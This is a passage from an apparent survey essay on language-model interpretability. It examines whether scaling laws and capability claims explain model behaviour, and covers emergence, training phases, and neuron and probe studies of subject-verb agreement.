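Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the formula on the recovered data. It described the full dataset well, but it was less accurate when they fitted it only to runs that used less computation and then predicted runs that used up to 50 times as much as the largest of these. Its accuracy fell further as that gap widened. Close agreement with the runs used in the fit is therefore weak evidence that the formula will predict much larger runs accurately.

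Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the laws hold for models as small as 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings per size, but could not fit a reliable one with 4 or 16. However, when they repeated the fit on different samples of 128 runs, the estimates of *E* varied widely, and *E* dominates the prediction for a very large model.

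This uncertainty can change which design appears better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared transformers that normalise before each component (pre-norm) with transformers that normalise after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. When they fitted a separate *E* for each design, the curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one *E*. They favoured pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

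Fits can also be wrong by enough to matter in practice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, used small runs to predict the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11. Under the refitted formula, doubling the size of an 8-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by only about 0.04. The comparison is rough because the Guide Labs model learned to fill in masked tokens, so its loss is a different quantity.

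The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for the same amount of computation, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one web dataset and 73 billion on another. This difference overstates the effect of the data, because the 40 billion figure comes from the formula with its faulty constants and the 73 billion figure comes from a different method.

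### From loss to performance on tasks

Most users care about what a model can do, and loss is an imperfect guide to that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to loss. A common assumption is that performance follows a simple curve such as

*y* = *a* *e*^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the score, *x* measures how badly the model predicts a chosen sample of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others it got worse as loss improved, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

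Even the ranking of two training datasets can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Results also differed between studies, with performance on CommonsenseQA rising and falling in one study and following a clean trend in another that used different answer choices and model architectures.

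Within a single collection of models, performance can scale differently on different tasks. Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling law based on model size and data to each benchmark across their 92 models, before adding other design features to their regression. On TruthfulQA, scores appeared to fall and then rise with scale.

Loss is a better guide to capabilities when the training data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also compared pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss and found that they scored similarly on several easy tasks. They warn that this correspondence breaks down when the data changes.

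### Is a scaling law only a description?

Michaelov and colleagues count research on scaling laws as interpretability. A critic could object with this argument:

- Interpretability research seeks the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.
- A fitted curve does not identify a mechanism.
- Research that does not identify a mechanism only describes behaviour.
- Fitting scaling laws is therefore description, not interpretability.

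The opening premise agrees with Michaelov and colleagues' definition. The loss counts as behaviour because it summarises the probabilities that a model gives to text. But a study can help researchers look for mechanisms without identifying one itself, so the critic needs the stronger premise that anything short of a mechanism is mere description.

The claim that a curve does not identify a mechanism is mostly right, though the formula's terms do stand for limited size and limited training, which are real sources of loss. The two sets of constants show how poorly the data can separate these sources, and the formula doesn't show what a small network fails to compute. The formula also maps causes (size and data) to an effect (loss), but calling that a mechanism makes the word too loose to separate interpretability from evaluation.

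A scaling study is an experiment, because researchers set the number of parameters and training tokens themselves. Its results therefore support claims about what would have happened with a different design, which is why the weakest premise is that research can only describe if it doesn't identify a mechanism. Hoffmann and colleagues tested such a claim using DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, would use the same computation better. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

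The result supports the explanation that Gopher's performance was limited because its developers used too much of their computation on size and too little on text. The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources, and there was only one large run of each kind. But the scaling experiments had predicted the direction of the result, so these other changes are unlikely to account for all of it. Like a controlled comparison of two datasets, this explanation identifies a cause in the design but doesn't describe the network's internal computation.

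Defenders of scaling research can also argue that a theory of mechanisms must account for regularities. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depended only weakly on a network's shape when the number of parameters was fixed. Any theory that ties loss to depth alone or width alone has to explain that finding. This is a reason for interpretability researchers to care about scaling laws, but it does not show that fitting one is itself an explanation. A theory must also account for benchmark scores, yet recording them is evaluation rather than explanation.

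### Theories of the exponents

A scaling law would explain more if someone could derive its exponents from what happens inside networks. Several theories try to do this.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark propose that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the network needs the *k*-th skill with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), and each missing skill adds about the same loss whenever it is needed. If a network of *N* parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to *N*, the loss from the skills it lacks is proportional to *N*^−α. The average loss falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

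Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset from many small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. In real language models, the researchers grouped tokens by the gradients each one produced. Some groups looked like single skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. These groups are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than the artificial dataset because they depend on the settings of the clustering method and the researchers did not know the skills in advance.

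The theory also makes a prediction about data. If a network must meet a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, *D* tokens teach it a number of skills proportional to *D*^(1/(α+1)). The data exponent should then be

β = α/(α + 1).

If α is 0.348, the theory predicts a β of 0.258. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β at 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, so the prediction is off by about five standard errors. Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty fit agrees better with the theory, with a β of 0.285 against a predicted 0.253.

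*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) relates a network's loss to how it stores features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it stores them as directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap makes features interfere with each other. For random directions in a space of *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*, so doubling a network's width should halve the loss from interference. The researchers found this relation in a small artificial network with strong superposition, across many distributions of feature frequency, and roughly the same relation between width and loss in several families of open models.

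The refitted constants fit this theory well if developers make models deeper and wider at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters outside the embeddings as about 12 times the number of layers times the width squared. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, *N* grows as the width cubed, and a size exponent of 0.348 becomes a width exponent of 1.04, close to the predicted 1.

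The theory fits the results less well when depth and width change separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained a network with 6 layers of width 4,288, and its loss was within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers of width 1,600. The wider network had about 10% fewer parameters but was 2.7 times as wide, which should have reduced interference between stored features by more than 60%. Its lack of depth apparently offset the gain from its width. Interference can therefore explain only part of the size term, and it does not explain the data term.

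Li and Maddison describe their own theory as "mechanistic". They treat training as noisy movement down a bowl-shaped surface with infinitely many directions. The loss that a network could remove by moving in direction *n* is proportional to *n*^−*p*, and the curvature of the surface in that direction is proportional to *n*^−*q*. A network with *N* parameters can move only in the first *N* directions, so the loss from the rest is proportional to

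(*N* + 1)^−*p* + (*N* + 2)^−*p* + …,

which is close to *N*^−(*p*−1)/(*p* − 1) for large *N*. That makes α equal to *p* − 1. Progress is slowest where the surface curves least, which makes β equal to (*p* − 1)/*q*. The refitted exponents would then require a *p* of about 1.35 and a *q* of about 0.95.

This theory predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs used to fit it, and did better than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. It can also cover batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each update of its weights. Small batches make training noisier, and the theory predicted their effect well only after Li and Maddison included a proposed effect of normalisation, that it lowers the effective learning rate as the weights grow. This result favours an account of training that includes this effect over one that omits it. However, Li and Maddison estimated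 *p* and *q* from losses and not from the curvature of any network. They cite evidence that curvature in language models follows a power law, so a stricter test would measure its exponent and check whether it matches the one estimated from the losses.

All three theories concern the average loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho argue that a theory of scaling on tasks should also explain cases where scaling is unpredictable, and deriving a smooth loss curve does not explain those cases.

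Some scaling research counts as interpretability if the standard is that a study's results favour some explanations of a behaviour over others. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher meets this standard, and so do tests of theories of the scaling exponents. Fitting a curve only to forecast the next model's loss does not, because it doesn't help choose between explanations.

### Scaling laws and subject–verb agreement

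A scaling law for the loss gives little information about any one behaviour, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a verb with an attractor between it and its subject, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct form from 0.2 to 0.6. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 3, or 1.10, but the average loss falls by only 0.00011. Increasing a model from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters, with training data fixed at 20 billion tokens, lowers the predicted loss by 0.077, about 700 times as much. Agreement could therefore improve suddenly with no visible bend in the loss curve.

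Some behaviours can also get worse while the loss improves. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU overall, but lower on formal logic, econometrics, college mathematics and moral scenarios. Nobody could have used the formula to predict which scores would fall.

To predict subject-verb agreement in a larger model, a researcher can measure it directly in several small models trained on the same text and plot the gap between the logits for "are" and "is" against each model's loss. If the relation is smooth, it may extend to a somewhat larger model, but such extrapolations have sometimes failed on other tasks, so the prediction needs checking. The plot would not show whether the models match the verb to the subject or to the first noun. Sentences where the two methods give different verbs, such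 as those beginning "Near the cabinet, the keys", are too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss much.

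## Capabilities as explanations of behaviour

A scaling law can predict that a larger model will have a lower loss, but people usually explain what a model can do by naming its abilities. For example, they say that one model solves more equations than another because it is better at mathematics. Michaelov and colleagues count research on capabilities as interpretability, and describe capabilities as things that "underlie" other behaviours. If so, a claim about a capability has to add information beyond the results it is based on.

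### What a capability is

A capability is an ability that researchers infer from a model's performance on many tasks and use to explain or predict that performance. A benchmark score shows only how the model did on certain questions under certain conditions. Saying that the model has a capability is also a claim about how it would do on questions nobody has asked it yet.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4's tendency to call numbers composite. A model can have a capability that it is rarely disposed to use. In these terms, Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had changed models' dispositions but added little to their capabilities.

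A capability also differs from a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same capability. For example, a program can find the larger of two numbers with either the selection algorithm or the gap algorithm.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who says "the key to the cabinets are" still knows that the verb should be "is". The distinction matters for language models because every test requires more than the ability researchers want to measure.

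To test subject-verb agreement, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or show it both complete sentences and ask which is grammatical. To answer correctly, the model must also understand the question, compare two sentences and give its choice in the right form. *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tried both approaches. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results, and the models' answers matched their probabilities less well as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. A model can therefore give "are" a higher probability than "is" and still choose the wrong sentence when asked.

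Probabilities also reflect more than grammatical competence. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Text | "are" | "is" | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| The key to the cabinet | 0.01 | 0.30 | −3.40 |

The model assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" in both cases, so it gets the plural sentence wrong. But changing "key" to "keys" raises the log of the ratio of "are" to "is" by 3.2, which makes "are" about 25 times as probable relative to "is". The model responds to whether the noun is singular or plural, but a general bias toward the more common word "is" hides this.

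Researchers can protect any claim about a model's competence by blaming its failures on the test, so they need to say in advance which changes to the test should improve performance. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities. Models did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. This supports the view that some small models fail because of the format of the test.

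In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked whether a model's answers about grammar draw on the knowledge behind the probabilities it assigns to text. If they do, the model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than a very similar model's answers do. They tested 21 open models and found no good evidence of this. Writing grammatically and judging grammar may therefore be separate capabilities, and testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

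### Inferring an ability from many scores

Researchers usually infer capabilities from patterns in scores. The simplest approach assumes that each model *i* has a single ability, θᵢ, and that its expected score on benchmark *j* is

*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(λⱼθᵢ + *b*ⱼ)).

Here *b*ⱼ sets how easy the benchmark is for a model with an ability of zero, and the loading λⱼ sets how strongly the score depends on the ability. In item response theory, psychologists use similar formulas to estimate students' abilities from exam answers.

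The table gives an invented example with three grammar tests.

| Test | λ | *b* | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Pronouns | 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Word order in questions | 2 | −1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |

If a new model scores 95% on verb agreement, its estimated ability is 2, and the formula predicts 88% on pronouns and 95% on questions. A score of 40% on questions would be strong evidence against a single grammatical ability.

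Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a one-factor model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put OpenAI's model of that name at 167, the highest score up to then. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-4, from March 2023, about 126. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Doubling every θ and halving every λ would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would adding a constant to every θ and adjusting each *b*. A single number also can't show whether a model improved at everything or only at mathematics.

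A correlation between two scores across models does not establish that they reflect a common ability, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If training computation accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, their correlation across models is 0.9. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a related objection to the theory of general intelligence in 1916. He showed that test scores can correlate without any general ability if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small, separate abilities.

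### More than one ability

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a few underlying capabilities in the scores of about 100 public models. Using principal component analysis, they found that a few combinations of scores accounted for most of the variation between models. Within a family of related models, these combinations rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. The researchers could also use scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as agents.

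Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so they may not match abilities that people would recognise. Later work gave the factors a clearer interpretation. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a few skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, determine benchmark scores across model families. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues) separates a model's ability from the characteristics of individual questions, so a scaling law requires less testing.

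Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Each model has several abilities, and each ability is the sum of an amount shared by its family and an amount that depends on its number of parameters and training tokens. The researchers treated a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. The expected score on a benchmark is

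γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + *e*^−η),

where η is the sum of the model's abilities, each multiplied by that benchmark's loading, plus a constant. γ is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 for a test with four choices.

A standard criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters slightly favoured six abilities, but three of the six were highly correlated, so Cai and colleagues chose four. They also had to define the abilities, because mixing them together and adjusting the loadings to match leaves every prediction unchanged. To do this, they chose an "anchor" benchmark for each ability and required it to depend on that ability alone. The names of the four abilities therefore come partly from this choice. The loadings of the other eight benchmarks were not constrained this way, and they mostly fitted the names. GSM8K, for example, depended strongly on the ability anchored to another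 mathematics test.

The table shows how each ability changed with the natural logarithm of model size and training tokens.

| Ability | Anchor benchmark | Effect of parameters | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.432 | 0.774 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.190 | 0.324 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.840 | 0.384 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | BBH | 0.656 | 0.445 |

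The unit of ability here is the standard deviation between families. If we ignore a small interaction between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, doubling the training text raises mathematical ability by 0.774 × ln 2, or about 0.54 units, while doubling the number of parameters raises it by about 0.30. Common-sense ability depends more on the number of parameters than on the amount of training text.

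These associations come from existing models, so they could be confounded. Models in the same family often share a token count, so the estimates for tokens depend heavily on comparisons between families. Newer families tend to be trained on more and better text, so some of the effect attributed to quantity may be due to quality. The data come from two versions of a public leaderboard with different benchmarks, and only 98 of the 285 models appeared on both. The estimated links between old and new benchmarks depend on this overlap and on the assumption that the missing scores are not unusual.

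Cai and colleagues tested their approach by predicting the scores of models left out of the fit. They gave 95% prediction intervals for eleven such models. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The researchers also compared average errors with those of simpler methods:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
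|---|---|
| Training computation only | 14.2 |
| Size, tokens and their interaction | 11.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, two abilities | 7.9 |
| Sloth, best version | 5.9 |
| Computation plus an adjustment for each family | 4.8 |

The most accurate method in the table fits each benchmark separately, with terms for model family and computation, and does not use abilities. The two-ability version did better than this baseline on MATH, with an error of 4.4 points against 8.2, but far worse on instruction following, with 18.3 against 6.4. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slightly less accurate overall and defend it as easier to interpret. Their results show that a few abilities can summarise many scores but are not needed to predict them accurately.

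### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If capabilities can appear without warning, developers can't rely on tests of small models to predict what a large one will do.

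Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring method can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Log of whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
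| 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The model learns a great deal as its accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it still fails most questions. A further rise to 0.99 brings its score to 90%. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has only about an 18% chance of getting at least one of 200 questions right, so its measured score will usually be zero.

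Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct choice highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens needed changing to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

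This shows that a sudden jump in a score does not imply a sudden change in the model, but it does not prove that every ability develops gradually. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. If a model has either learned a procedure or not, it might get half its answers completely right and half completely wrong. Its accuracy would then be 0.5 by either measure, and a sudden rise in the score would reflect a sudden change in what it had learned. The all-or-nothing score also remains relevant even when a smooth measure is available, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with nine correct digits out of ten.

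Later research supports parts of both positions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tasks. The logarithm might help because it removes the compounding that makes the score jump. In the last column of the table, it is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per token. However, the result covers only a selection of tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found no such regularity on most of the tasks they examined.

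*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots performance against training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The threshold remained with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every case.

Wu and Lo found another way that an average can hide progress. When they sorted questions by difficulty, they saw that as models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The overall score stayed flat while these opposite trends cancelled out, then climbed once both groups were improving. Separating the questions by difficulty can therefore reveal a coming rise before the overall score changes.

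The evidence suggests that emergence is several different phenomena. Some jumps in measured performance come from how answers are scored, some come from averaging over different questions, and some remain after researchers account for both.

### Phases of behaviour during training

Abilities also develop within a single training run. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied how much of a model's behaviour at each checkpoint follows from simple properties of words. They fitted

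log *P* = *a* + *w*₁ × frequency + *w*₂ × 5-gram + *w*₃ × similarity,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a word. Frequency is the logarithm of how common the word is. The 5-gram term is the logarithm of how often the word follows the four words before it, estimated from shorter sequences if the longer one is missing. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of its context.

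They applied the formula to 1,418 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that did not occur in the training data. In the first phase of training, the weight on frequency rose sharply. In the second, it fell while the weight on 5-grams rose. In the third, the weights began to settle. At the peak of the frequency effect, the formula accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance in log probabilities, depending on the model. This share then fell, most sharply for the largest models, but remained at least half.

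The researchers also trained 18 models of their own to test whether architecture mattered. They used six random seeds for each of three designs (a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network). For each seed, they trained all three designs on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. This is good evidence that the phases don't depend on attention, at least in models of about 130 to 170 million parameters.

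Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself produce the phases. That is plausible, but every model in the study learned the same task, so the experiment could not show what happens under a different one. The formula also describes only outputs, so it does not show that a network computes 5-gram probabilities internally.

The phases suggest a test using the cabinet sentence. A model in the first phase should prefer "is", because it is the more common word. A model that relies on 5-grams can learn to prefer "are", because the four preceding words, "keys to the cabinet", include the subject. Adding an adjective, as in "The keys to the old cabinet", means that "keys" is no longer among those four words. If the model then switches to "is", its earlier success came from a short sequence of words. If it still prefers "are", it has learned something beyond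 5-grams, and a grammatical ability becomes a better explanation.

### Is "arithmetic ability" an empty explanation?

In a play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which only restates the effect. Critics can make the same objection to explaining a model's behaviour by its capabilities. If a model's arithmetic scores are the only evidence for its arithmetic ability, the ability can't explain the scores.

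The objection succeeds against many ordinary claims about capabilities, but not all. A capability can explain behaviour if it predicts results on tasks that weren't used to identify it, or predicts what will happen when someone changes the model, its training or the test. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers well. If it has a general ability to add, it should do about as well on sums that are rare in its training text as on common ones. If it has memorised common sums, it should do worse on rare ones. Unlike an appeal to dormitive power, the claim that the model has a general ability to add therefore rules out a possible result.

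By this standard, the jumps Wei and colleagues report are observations that need explaining. The Epoch index comes closer, because it can predict a model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't been tested on. But its single number does little to show why one model outperforms another, and its main use is to summarise. Ruan and colleagues' prediction of performance on agent tasks from simpler benchmarks is better evidence of a real capability, since the two kinds of task look quite different.

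Cai and colleagues' study meets the standard only in part. It predicts the scores of new models, but a method that does not use abilities predicts them slightly better. The researchers also estimated a higher instruction-following ability for the chat version of Yi-1.5, a family of open models, than for the base version. Because the ability is anchored to IFEval, this difference may largely restate a higher IFEval score rather than explain what fine-tuning changed. Improvement on an instruction-following test left out of the analysis would be stronger evidence.

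The study does make claims that researchers could test by training models. For a budget of about 1.6 × 10²² operations, it recommends 0.18 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 17.8 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Such extreme recommendations are suspect because the formula includes almost no interaction between size and tokens, so it favours putting as much as possible into whichever has the larger effect, and because both token counts lie at the edge of the permitted range. Training less extreme pairs of models with equal computation could still show whether mathematics benefits more from text and common sense more from size.

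Research on test formats gives stronger grounds for explaining behaviour by capabilities. Hu and Frank's account predicts that an easier format will help small models most, and the easier format did help them most. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of the prime-number scores also made a prediction that proved correct.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that attention heads in models similar to BERT specialised in grammatical relations quite abruptly, and that scores on a range of grammar tests improved soon afterwards. When they changed the training to suppress this specialisation, the grammatical abilities did not develop properly. The experiment links a capability to a cause inside the network, and it could have shown that there was no such link.

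A similar experiment could test whether a single grammatical ability explains why a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A researcher could train models on text with extra attractors, such as "cabinet", and then test them on verbs, pronouns and the word order of questions. If performance on all three improved in the proportions their loadings predict, a shared ability would explain the result well. If only performance on verbs improved, "grammatical ability" would be a name for several separate skills.

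## Neurons, probes and learned features

To find what causes a behaviour inside a network, researchers first have to read its internal state, usually thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. They can study single neurons, train a classifier on all the numbers at once, or learn a new set of features to describe them. For the cabinet sentence, each method can help show where a model holds the information that "keys" is plural, but finding that information doesn't show that the model uses it to choose "are".

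### Two neurons that carry grammatical number

In a neuron study, researchers match a unit's activity to a property of the text, then switch the unit off to see whether the behaviour gets worse. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did both for subject–verb agreement in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Their LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had 1,300 units in two layers.

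They generated sentences with fixed structures and measured how often the network gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they ablated each unit in turn, holding its activation at zero, and repeated the tests. Only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences, those with an attractor.

| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
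|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Small or no drop |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Small or no drop | 54.2% |
| The boy greets | 100% | Small or no drop | Small or no drop |

Ablating a unit can harm a network simply by giving later computations a value they rarely receive. That kind of damage would probably affect singular and plural subjects alike. Here, removing unit 776 seriously hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular, so the two units probably encode the subject's grammatical number.

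Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the units keep the number until the verb. An LSTM unit updates its stored value *C* at each word by

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*N*ₜ,

where *N*ₜ is a new value computed from the current word and its context. The forget gate *f*ₜ and the input gate *i*ₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that at "keys" the new value is −0.9, *f* is 0 and *i* is 1, so the unit stores −0.9. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0 throughout "to the cabinet", the unit still holds −0.9 when the network predicts the verb. With the gates reversed at "cabinet", the value for "cabinet" would replace it. The gates of both number units roughly followed the first pattern, and the units' output weights pushed singular and plural verbs in opposite directions.

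The gates also need a signal for when to store the number and when to release it. The researchers found that the activity of unit 1150 tracked the structure of the sentence and that the unit had strong connections to the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the activity of one such syntax unit followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb across various constructions.

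Units other than 776 and 988 also carried information about the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the number from these other units when the subject appeared, and it still worked for the next few words. But around a second noun that differed in number from the subject (an attractor), it ranked singular and plural subjects the wrong way round, because these units followed the most recent noun. A test only at the subject would therefore have shown its number in many places, most of which were no help in a sentence with an attractor.

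This study describes an internal state and also explains a behaviour. It identifies where the network stores the number, what protects it and how it reaches the verb, and the ablations support the main causal claim. The key findings also held for networks trained with other random seeds and settings. They don't apply directly to transformers, which bring information forward through attention instead of a stored value. In any network, an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that has an effect, because another component may compensate for the missing unit.

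### Neurons with several meanings

Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores features as overlapping directions.

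Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. A plural noun produces the activations (1, 0), a past-tense verb (0, 1) and French text (0.71, 0.71). A researcher who tests the first neuron only on English nouns will call it a plural neuron, but that label is accurate only for the sentences tested. The neuron also responds to French, so ablating it will harm the model's handling of both plurals and French.

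A study of single neurons therefore supports a claim only about the property and the range of text that the researchers tested. To claim more, they have to look for other inputs that activate the neuron or stop treating the neuron as the unit of analysis. In this example, the two neurons together distinguish the three features, provided that plurals and past tenses rarely occur at the same position.

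### Training a probe

A probe reads a property from many activations at once, so no single neuron has to represent it. To probe for the number of the subject, a researcher would:

1. Collect sentences and label each subject as singular or plural.
2. Run the language model on them and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word before the verb.
3. Train a classifier on most of the sentences, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged.
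4. Test the classifier on the remaining sentences, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes

*P*(plural) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the probe's weights *w* and *b*. The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Some researchers prefer a probe with a hidden layer, a small MLP, because a model may store a property in a form that no linear probe can read. If two activations have the same sign for plural subjects and opposite signs for singular ones, a linear probe can do no better than chance on them, while an MLP can read the number perfectly.

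*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out a different problem with more powerful probes. If activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned and reveal little about how the language model organises information.

### Control tasks

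Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the same probe a task with no linguistic content. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe chooses among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Cabinet" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

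selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

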